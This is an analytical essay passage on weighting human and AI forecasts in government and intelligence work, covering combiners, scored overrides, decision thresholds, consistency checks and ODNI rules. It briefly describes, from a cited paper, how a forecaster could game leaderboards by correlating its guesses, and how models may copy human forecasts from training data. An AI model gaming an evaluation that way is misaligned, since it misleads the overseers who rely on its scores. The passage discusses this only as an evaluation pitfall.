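Some algebra shows when a tie-breaker can beat the AI. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right, and assume that everyone's errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. Its accuracy is therefore

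*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*.

This is greater than *a* only if

*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

If people are right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than 84.5% of the time. This limit is 69.2% for people who are right 60% of the time and 94.1% for people who are right 80% of the time. For example, if people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI improves to 90%, the tree rises only to 86.8%, which is worse than using the AI alone.

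The limit arises because the tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it. The tree therefore helps only if two people who agree with each other are more likely to be right than the AI. For that to be true, the AI's odds of being right must be lower than the square of one person's odds. A person who is right 70% of the time has odds of 2.33 to 1, and the square of 2.33 is about 5.4, so the AI must be right less than about 84.5% of the time.

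Real people share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time, the limit for people who are right 70% of the time falls from 84.5% to about 75%. If the second person always copies the first, the tree is only as accurate as one person. In the data from IARPA's competition, people's answers matched one another's much more closely than they matched the machine's, which helps explain why the tree didn't beat the machine.

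An office can improve on the tree by using the AI's probability for each question. If the AI is well calibrated, two independent people who are each right 70% of the time should overrule an answer it gives with 60% confidence, but not one it gives with 90%. This also produces a probability, which the tree alone doesn't. If the AI gives the ceasefire a 60% chance of holding and both people expect it to collapse, the chance falls to about 22% if their errors are independent, or about 33% if the second person copies the first half the time. Both figures are probably too low, because people tend to be less accurate than usual on questions that are close to even.

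The office can also move the AI's threshold away from 50%. If missing a collapse would be much worse than raising a false alarm, the office could treat the AI's forecast as a warning of collapse unless it gives the ceasefire at least an 80% chance of holding. Below 80%, the tree would then predict that the ceasefire will hold only if both people expect it to.

### An AI that combines last

People can also forecast first and leave the final number to an AI. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, tried this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Every quarter since 1999, the bank has asked experts at financial and other institutions to forecast growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. Researchers have found it hard to beat a simple average of the answers.

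Ren and Wang gave the language model Qwen the experts' forecasts and the actual figures for the previous three quarters. They told it to give more weight to experts with good records, correct for experts who react late, and consider recent trends. One year ahead, its forecasts had errors about 11% lower than those of the simple average. The improvement was about 23% for growth and 6% for unemployment, with no clear difference for inflation. Two years ahead, there was no statistically significant improvement overall.

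The result is fragile. With DeepSeek instead of Qwen, the one-year improvement was about 8% and not significant at the 5% level. When Ren and Wang removed any one of the three instructions to Qwen, the improvement fell to 4% or less and was not significant either. The comparison is also uneven, because the instruction about trends lets the model make its own forecast from recent data, which a simple average of experts can't do.

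A more serious problem is that the instructions included the real date of each forecast. Qwen may have learned from its training data how the European economy performed in those years, and Ren and Wang report no test for this. Telling a model to ignore past outcomes wouldn't solve the problem, since *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites evidence that models can't do this reliably. Only a test on future quarters could show whether the improvement is real.

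Ren and Wang also changed the model's instructions to give it a positive, neutral or negative outlook on the market. With the same expert answers, the positive outlook produced consistently lower unemployment forecasts, and higher growth forecasts around turning points. Unlike a fixed formula, an AI combiner therefore lets whoever writes its instructions influence the final number, perhaps without meaning to.

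An AI combiner is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as one of the forecasters it is combining. Suppose a human and an AI are equally accurate with independent errors, and ignore the part of the outcome that is pure luck. If each alone has a mean squared error of 1, their average has an error of 0.5. Now suppose the combiner is the same model as the AI forecaster, forms the same view, and averages its own view with the other two. The AI's view then gets two thirds of the weight, and the error rises to 0.56. An equally accurate third view with independent errors would have reduced the error to 0.33.

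The office also loses a check on the AI forecaster's errors. If the AI forecaster missed a broken leg because its search tool didn't find the report, a combiner with the same tool will probably miss it too. The combiner may then treat the human's lower figure as a mistake, when that figure is the only sign that something is wrong. Using another company's model helps only partly, since Spiro found that models from different companies share many errors.

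To reduce these risks, an office can give the combiner the human team's reasons as well as its forecast, and run it on a different model and search tool from the AI forecaster's. The office should also compare the combiner's scores with those of a plain average of the same forecasts. If the combiner doesn't beat the average, a formula can set the weights instead, and the combiner can still list facts that appear in only one of the forecasts.

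### A scored override rule

An office that wants to keep the benefit of broken-leg knowledge without the cost of routine tinkering could use the following rule.

1. The office records the formula's forecast before anyone proposes a change.
2. The person who wants a change writes down a specific fact, its source, and why the existing forecasts probably don't reflect it. If the fact isn't secret, someone gives it to the AI and reruns the forecast first.
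3. Nobody may make a change of less than five percentage points. One person may move the forecast by up to 15 points. For a larger change, a second person sees the fact but not the proposed figure, and makes a separate forecast. The office uses the smaller of the two changes, or keeps the formula's forecast if they point in opposite directions.
4. When the question resolves, the office scores the forecast before and after the change. If the limits reduced or blocked a change, it also scores the figure the person originally wanted.

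The exact limits are a matter of judgment, and an office whose AI varies a lot between runs should raise the minimum. Forecasts close to 0% or 100% need different limits, because a move from 2% to 6% triples the chance but falls below the five-point minimum. For forecasts below 10% or above 90%, the office could drop the minimum and let one person change the odds by at most a factor of two.

For the ceasefire, suppose the formula gives 45%, but the team leader wants 20% because a negotiator has told her that one side plans to withdraw. A colleague who sees the same report, but not her figure, chooses 30%, so the ministry issues that figure. Its record might look like this, where a positive gain means the change improved the Brier score.

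| Question | Before | After | Outcome | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire holds for 90 days | 45% | 30% | No | 0.2025 | 0.0900 | +0.1125 |
| Central bank cuts rates | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.0400 | +0.0500 |
| Government falls by June | 20% | 35% | No | 0.0400 | 0.1225 | −0.0825 |

The total gain is 0.08, but three changes are too few to judge anyone. Even if a person's revised figure is exactly right every time, a change of size *d* on a question with a roughly even chance improves the score by only *d*² on average, while luck moves each result up or down by about *d*. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, the office needs about 4/*d*² results, which is 44 changes of 30 points, 178 changes of 15 points or 1,600 changes of five points. This is another reason to ban small changes, since an office would almost never find out whether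 they helped.

The office therefore has to pool the results of all its staff, and it should separately total the changes that moved a forecast towards the outcome the office hoped for. It also has to act on the totals. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

If the total gain after 50 changes is negative, for example, the office could halve the 15-point limit. Fifty results wouldn't prove that the changes were harmful, but the people making them should have to show that their changes help. The office should keep recording and scoring the changes that people would have made under the old limit, so that it can restore the limit if those forecasts beat the formula's.

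## Oversight of strategic forecasts

Learned weights and scored overrides both depend on resolved questions, which are scarce for strategic forecasts. Officials and executives use these forecasts for high-stakes decisions about policy, security or business. The forecasts often look years ahead and concern rare events, such as the outbreak of a war, so an office can rely on a poor forecaster, human or AI, for years before the outcomes reveal the problem.

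### Why tournament accuracy may not carry over

Good Judgment pointed out that most ForecastBench questions that had resolved by early 2026 were short-range and rich in data, while the longer-range ones were still open. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this point, but the author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who is much more optimistic about AI, also sees less evidence about how well AI forecasts long-term, society-wide and very strange events. He asked two AI systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasts are reliable. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasts the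 first time they really challenged his views. An official who favours a particular policy could use the same excuse to ignore almost any unwelcome forecast.

Tournaments are also a poor test of how well anyone forecasts very unlikely events. If a type of attack has a 3% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 3%. A tournament would almost never detect that difference, even though the first forecaster understates the probability by a factor of three. Telling 10% from 20% is easier but still slow. If events that a forecaster puts at 10% really happen 20% of the time, an office needs about 85 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the error. At five cases a year, that takes 17 years, and the AI will have changed many times by then.

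Strategic questions often aren't independent of one another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how a forecaster could exploit this. Before an evenly matched presidential election, it could guess the winner and make all its other political forecasts fit that guess. Half the time it would do extremely well, which gives it a better chance of topping a leaderboard than a well-calibrated rival has. Forecasts about a war can be linked in the same way if they all depend on whether a single leader has decided to attack. Twenty good forecasts may then be little better evidence of skill than one correct guess about that decision.

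The same paper warns that a language model can appear to forecast as well as people by copying human forecasts from its training data or search results. A question based on classified intelligence has no market price or public forecasts to copy. An AI that matches top human forecasters on public questions could therefore do worse than them on classified ones, and no published test shows whether it does.

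Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. Suppose the ministry puts the chance that the ceasefire will collapse at 60%, sends monitors, and sees the ceasefire hold. The forecast gets a bad score, although it may have prevented the collapse. The ministry could instead ask for the chance of a collapse if it sends no monitors, but if it then sends them, it can't find out what would have happened without them. Conditional forecasts can also mislead about the effect of an action, a problem Astral Codex Ten illustrates with an election. If ministries usually send monitors to the shakiest ceasefires, the chance that a ceasefire holds if monitors are sent could be low even though monitors help, because the decision to send them is a sign of trouble. An AI can estimate what difference the monitors would make, which is what the ministry really cares about, but nobody can score that estimate from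 a single case.

A government planning a surprise attack has good reason to plant false reports in the sources an AI reads. Few people have as strong a reason to deceive forecasters about tournament questions such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries, so an AI's success on those questions is weak evidence that it can resist deception.

All these problems affect people too. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved fairly soon, and governments were deceiving human analysts long before AI existed. The lack of evidence is a reason to keep the weights close to their starting point, not to assume that people forecast wars better than AI does.

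### Accountability, secrets and values

The usual argument for giving people the final word is that somebody must answer for the result. As Berger and colleagues note, the law can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm, and the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Similarly, *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, makes staff at US intelligence agencies responsible for any analysis or decision that draws on AI.

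A person can be accountable for a forecast without choosing the number. A minister can answer for adopting a formula, just as she answers for a safety procedure that engineers wrote. She needs to know who set the weights, why, and what would make the ministry change them. If she instead signs each forecast but can't check it, she takes the blame for something she had little control over.

People may also know things the AI can't. This is a good reason to include a human forecast, but it justifies a human override only when the information arrives late or is too sensitive to share. Agencies can run an AI on a classified network, and ODNI's directive already requires them to keep AI on systems approved for the data it handles. If a source is so secret that only three people know about it, one of the three should be able to change the forecast, under the same limits and scoring as any other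 override.

The argument from values supports giving people the final word on how to act on a forecast, because only people should decide what risks are worth taking. But their values shouldn't change the forecast itself, since the chance of an attack doesn't depend on how much a minister cares about her staff. If she is especially anxious to protect them, she should act at a lower probability and leave the forecast unchanged. De Neufville points out that decision makers have trouble using the probability of a single outcome. To decide well, they also have to understand why the outcome is likely, what would change it and what the alternatives are.

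### Overrides, rubber stamps and pressure

One argument against giving humans the final word is the evidence that their overrides often make forecasts worse, particularly when the overrides are small or optimistic. Ordinary forecasting teams can address this by scoring overrides, but scores for strategic forecasts come too slowly. A ministry can still apply the other parts of the override rule and test how the same people's overrides perform on short-range questions.

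A tired official may also approve whatever the AI produces. Requiring a signature doesn't prevent this, since she can sign without reading. A better remedy is to have an analyst record a forecast before seeing the AI's and to send large disagreements to someone senior, though this takes staff time. In the ten sets of decisions Berger and colleagues studied, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases. At those rates, an office with 400 yes-or-no questions would need a second person for 88 to 196 of them. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to the most experienced people, who are expensive but needed in only a minority of cases.

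Political pressure is harder to deal with, because superiors can put pressure on anybody who has the power to change the forecast. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Curlee argues that US intelligence staff are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that staying silent is the only way to keep their jobs. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026), O'Neill, a former CIA official, sees the choice of acting intelligence director as a sign that the office may be taking on a more political function. ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets the main rules for US intelligence analysis, forbids analysts to shape a judgment to suit a policy. It also provides an ombuds to whom they can complain, but the ombuds works inside the office whose independence O'Neill questions.

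Governments could influence a formula that weights human and AI forecasts by choosing an AI model whose forecasts suit them or, as Astral Codex Ten suggests, by forcing developers to bias one. But the formula is harder to manipulate on a particular question if the office fixes the weights months earlier, before anyone knows whether the minister will prefer the human forecast or the AI's. Changing the weights later also leaves a record.

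### A formula for the number, people for the rest

These arguments suggest that people should write the question, choose the weights and decide what to do, while a formula calculates the probability. The minister can still act against the forecast, but she must say so rather than have someone adjust the probability to match her view.

US agencies would need an exception to adopt a formula that nobody could overrule, because ODNI's AI directive requires that staff be able to challenge an AI's findings and to reject or replace them when appropriate. A formula that staff could override only on the basis of documented facts would probably satisfy that requirement.

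The division also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the question. A minister who wants a reassuring number can ask whether either government will formally withdraw from the ceasefire, instead of whether there will be heavy fighting, which is more likely. The ministry should therefore have someone else check the wording, and should forecast a few related questions alongside the minister's. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking on Harvard Kennedy School's panel, wants forecasters to start with questions that policymakers care about. That makes forecasts more useful but also gives policymakers more chances to choose a convenient question.

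Even when a formula sets the probability, a person should approve any action based on it. If the ministry has a standing rule to send monitors above a certain probability, for example, someone should still confirm the order, because the rule can't account for everything that matters on the day.

### When a 20% warning triggers action

Suppose the ministry has to decide whether to evacuate an embassy that might come under attack within a month. Evacuation costs $15 million and removes the danger to staff. If an attack comes while they are still there, the ministry counts the harm as equivalent to $100 million. Evacuation is worth its cost when

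probability of attack × $100 million > $15 million,

which means when the probability is above 15%. A 20% warning triggers an evacuation, and a 10% warning doesn't.

In this example, the AI's forecast is 20% and the human team's is 10%. Past results suggest a human weight of 0.3, which gives a combined forecast of 17%, and the example assumes that this is also the true chance. Some officials want to give the human team more weight so that people stay in control. The table shows how much accuracy this would lose, calculated as the squared error in the weight times the squared difference between the two forecasts.

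| Human weight | Combined forecast | Decision | Worsening of expected Brier score | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | Evacuate | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 16% | Evacuate | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 14% | Stay | 0.0009 | $2 million |
| 1.0 | 10% | Stay | 0.0049 | $2 million |

Doubling the human weight to 0.6 worsens the Brier score too little for anyone to notice in the ministry's records. But it reverses the decision, with an expected cost of $17 million for staying and $15 million for leaving. An office that judged its weights only by Brier scores would conclude that the extra human weight does almost no harm. That is true on most questions, because the forecast is far from any threshold and the decision stays the same.

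Extra human weight doesn't make the ministry more cautious, either. If the forecasts were reversed, with the AI at 10% and the human team at 20%, moving the human weight from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the combined forecast from 13% to 16%. If 13% was right, the ministry would then evacuate when it should have stayed, again losing $2 million on average. A minister who wants more caution can instead count the harm of an attack as $200 million, which lowers the threshold to 7.5%, so the ministry evacuates at every weight in the table.

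The briefing should show the decision-maker when the weight given to the human and AI forecasts could affect her decision. In this case, it could state that the combined forecast is 17%, that the human team and the AI disagree, and that the combined forecast would fall below the threshold if the human team had more than half the weight. She can then ask what information each forecast is based on before she decides.

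An analyst who opposes the evacuation might try to manipulate the combined forecast. If she spoke for the whole human team and reported 0% instead of 10%, the combined forecast would drop from 17% to 14% and the staff would stay. Scoring would do little to deter her, since the lie would worsen her expected score by only 0.01 if she really believes 10%. Taking the median of five analysts' forecasts is a better defence, because one extreme answer can't move it far. It also helps if she doesn't know the AI's forecast, because then she can't work out how far to exaggerate.

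The ministry also has to expect false alarms. Even if the 17% forecast is exactly right every time, there is a 16% chance that no attack follows any of ten such warnings. Officials may then regard the forecasts as useless, although the ten evacuations cost $150 million and prevented harm with an expected value of $170 million. On the Harvard Kennedy School panel, Kayyem proposed judging disaster management by the harm it avoids, which is a fairer test of a warning than whether the disaster came.

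### Checks that need no outcomes

An office can check a forecast for some faults on the day it arrives, for example by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. If an AI says a ceasefire has a 60% chance of holding for 90 days, it must also say that the ceasefire has at least a 60% chance of holding for 30 days and exactly a 40% chance of collapsing within 90.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind. They treat the forecasts as betting prices and work out how much profit a trader could guarantee whatever happened. For an event with a forecast of *a*, and its opposite with a forecast of *b*, the profit is

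−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The measure is zero when *a* and *b* add up to one. Paleka and colleagues count a result of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the result for forecasts of 50% and 60%. If the AI gave a ceasefire a 60% chance of holding and a 55% chance of collapsing, the result would be 0.023. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so a total five points short of 100% produces a result about six times as large for forecasts of 2% and 93% as for 50% and 45%. This suits warnings about rare events, where a difference of a few percentage points can mean a risk several times higher.

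More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The best single check was on conditional forecasts. The chance of peace talks, multiplied by the chance that the ceasefire holds if there are talks, has to equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92. The check on opposites was less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, and they acknowledge that part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

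An AI can also pass some of these checks with uninformative forecasts. If it answers 50% to every question, its answers are consistent for opposites and for different wordings of the same question. They fail the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. An office should therefore use several checks together.

Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research showing the reverse effect, in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also made it more consistent. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that AI agents gave incompatible probabilities to the true and false versions of a claim. Forcing the two probabilities to add up to one could produce a less accurate forecast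 than the better of the two original wordings did.

Contradictions are still common. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite should have totaled 100%, but they typically missed by about 22 points (a mean squared error of 0.047). They then trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the forecasts together. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Contradictions are therefore most useful as a prompt to check which line of reasoning is wrong. An office could get much of the gain in accuracy more simply by averaging ten runs of the same forecaster, which improved the score by 6.6%.

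People create contradictions too. A team leader who cuts the 90-day forecast from 60% to 35% has to cut the 120-day forecast to 35% or less, but may forget to. Checking overrides for consistency takes almost no effort, but it can't detect a false belief that affects every answer. An AI that has accepted a planted report of troop withdrawals could give perfectly consistent forecasts that are all too optimistic.

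A second AI may catch that mistake if it comes from another developer and uses a different search tool. If it forecasts 35% and the first AI forecasts 60%, someone should find out why. The gap has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same AI, or the office will end up investigating noise. Agreement is less informative, because unrelated models share many errors and may have read the same planted report.

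A source audit addresses this more directly. An analyst opens the reports that influenced the forecast most, traces each to whoever first published it, and counts how many are independent. She can then remove a doubtful report and run the AI again to see how far the forecast moves. If one anonymous post accounts for the difference between 10% and 20%, the minister should know that before ordering an evacuation. US agencies have begun to standardise part of this work. Federal News Network reports that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. An audit can still miss a good forgery, information the AI absorbed in training, and important reports that the AI's search never found.

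If analysts record their forecasts before anyone sees the AI's, comparing the two can reveal problems that the other checks miss, especially when the analysts have private sources. But analysts who rely on the same newspapers as the AI may make the same mistake, and some will consult a chatbot first without saying so. A large gap between the human and AI forecasts identifies a question that deserves more work, but it doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

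### What official bodies require and do

Official rules cover how analysts should express a forecast in much more detail than who should have the final word on it. ODNI's analytic standards were partly a response to the flawed 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to National Intelligence University, contained unexplained statements of confidence. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well agencies express uncertainty, and the first version of the standards followed in 2007.

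The current version makes analysts choose from a fixed list of terms, each with a range of probabilities. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. These ranges are too coarse for the embassy, because forecasts of 10% and 17% are both "very unlikely", although one means staying and the other means leaving. A forecast of 20% is on the border between two terms. Britain's intelligence assessors use a similar list, the Probability Yardstick, where 10% and 20% are both "highly unlikely". An office with a threshold inside one of these ranges has to give the number as well as the term.

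Other parts of the standards would help with hybrid forecasting. They require analysts to describe their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives when an unlikely event could have a large impact. They also require analysts to explain changes in their judgments. If a forecast rises from 10% to 20% because the office gave the AI more weight, the office should explain this in the briefing so that the minister doesn't attribute the change to events abroad.

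A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments says that in practice only a tiny percentage of them used the official probability scale, which the writer calls restrictive and cumbersome. At Harvard Kennedy School, Tetlock gave another reason for avoiding numbers, which is that a prominent expert who makes a numerical forecast can at best tie with others and more often risks losing status.

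Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many intelligence staff also resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer critical reviews of the analysis. The US standards reflect that preference: they require every agency to review its products but don't require it to score its probabilities against outcomes. Without scores, an agency has no evidence for deciding how much weight to give human and AI forecasts in a hybrid team.

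Governments have also tried platforms that score forecasts for accuracy. Britain's Cabinet Office opened one for officials, called Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reported that the US National Intelligence Council was about to test crowd forecasting again, after earlier attempts to make it permanent had failed. In May 2025, RAND said its Forecasting Initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RAND has since closed the initiative, leaving a read-only archive.

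That archive illustrates how slowly evidence builds up. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters made about 200,000 forecasts, but RAND scored only 298 questions. Even with 298 scored questions, a ministry whose human and AI forecasts typically differed by ten points would have a standard error of about 0.18 on its estimated weight. A single office working on long-range questions will usually have far fewer scored questions.

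In a later RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) more modestly want forecasts to support established methods such as scenario planning and red teams, not replace them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* suggests putting forecasts in regular briefings and reviewing how they influenced decisions. Such reviews would be especially useful for strategic forecasts, because an agency can learn whether anyone used a forecast long before it can judge its accuracy.

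Recent US activity has focused on adopting AI quickly. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) describes new policies and standards meant to speed up adoption. DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the CIA's director as saying that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach, in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate calendar in May, has sections on analytic standards, AI policy, labels for AI output in targeting, and the danger that AI could cause accidental escalation. Another section would prohibit participation in prediction markets.

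The AI directive of 2025 remains the most relevant text for hybrid teams. Besides keeping staff responsible, it requires agencies to audit their AI, test it for unexpected changes in performance and, with some exceptions, tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced what they are reading. Most of its rules don't cover free public AI that staff use on the same terms as everyone else. They might therefore not apply to an analyst who consults a free chatbot before recording her "independent" forecast, even though doing so undermines the check that an independent forecast provides.

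### Lost skills and a shared model

People can make good final decisions on forecasts only if they stay good at forecasting. Berger and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, where AI advises and a person decides, as paradoxical because it preserves the person's final say but can weaken the skill needed to use it. They cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Nobody has shown a similar loss among forecasters.

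If relying on the AI does erode forecasters' skills, the weight formula will make the problem worse. Analysts who rely on the AI get less practice and their forecasts add less to the combined forecast, so the formula lowers their weight, and the office sees less reason to pay for their practice. Each step is correct on the evidence available at the time, but the office ends up without people who can write a good question, notice a planted report or take over when the AI fails.

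Recording human forecasts first helps to prevent this, because it makes analysts work through a question unaided. A ministry that can't do this for every question could do it for a quarter of them. It should compare the results with something other than its current AI, such as market prices, since otherwise it can't tell whether its analysts are getting worse or the AI is getting better. If unaided forecasts do get worse, it would be better to give analysts more practice than to give their forecasts more weight, which would only increase the effect of worse forecasts on the average.

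When several agencies rely on the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake, and no single agency can see this risk in its own records. If each AI system has a 20% chance of missing the signs of an attack, three agencies using separate systems with independent errors have a 0.8% chance of all missing them. If all three closely follow the same system, the chance is close to 20%. Real systems share some errors, so using different ones helps less than this example suggests. Even so, the government as a whole could be less safe if every agency reasonably chose the most accurate model.

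The minister would see three agencies agree on 10% and probably take this as confirmation. Under ODNI's analytic standards, agencies are to report significant disagreements with one another, but a shared model can prevent those disagreements. One faulty update or successful deception also affects every forecast at once. The AI directive requires a central registry of the agencies' models. If each forecast also listed the model behind it, the person preparing the minister's briefing could see that all three used the same one, and count the AI's estimate only once.
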